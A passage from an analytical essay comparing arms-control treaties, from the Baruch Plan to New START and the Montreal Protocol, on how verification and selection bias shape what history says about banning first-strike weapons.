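|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No | Never tried | Never tried | No |
| 1963 test ban | Yes, except underground tests | Yes, from outside | Not those who stayed out | After hundreds of tests |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | No | Not before the Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Large stocks, yes | Weakly | After several wars |
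| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, unequal ones | Mostly, at declared sites | Sometimes | After five states had the bomb |
| New START | Yes, until 2026 | On site until 2020 | By ending the limits | After the Cold War |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes, from air samples | Yes, through trade | Before the worst damage |

The chemical and biological weapons treaties have nearly the same number of members, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. They probably helped keep countries from building a secret chemical programme as large as the Soviet biological one. But the chemical treaty also took effect after the Cold War, when Russia was poor and on better terms with the West, and large stocks of gas are harder to hide than bacteria. Comparing the two treaties therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to inspectors.

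Counting only the treaties that states signed is also misleading. If Fearon is right that governments seldom negotiate seriously over bans they can't enforce, the most difficult bans are missing from the record, and the success rate of actual negotiations overstates the chances of banning first-strike weapons.

The decisions within a case can be more informative than its outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend this approach for the Baruch Plan, since a single shock might have changed how the talks ended. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban the nuclear tests they could detect from outside, but left out the kind that needed inspectors. The leaders, rivalry and weapons were the same for both decisions, so they can't explain the difference. This contrast is good evidence that the difficulty of inspection prevented a wider ban, although both militaries may also have wanted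 to keep testing somewhere.

Evidence about a weapon that makes a first strike safe is harder to find, because no state has ever had one and given it up. The United States came closest in 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs and offered to give up that monopoly, but only after other countries had accepted international control.
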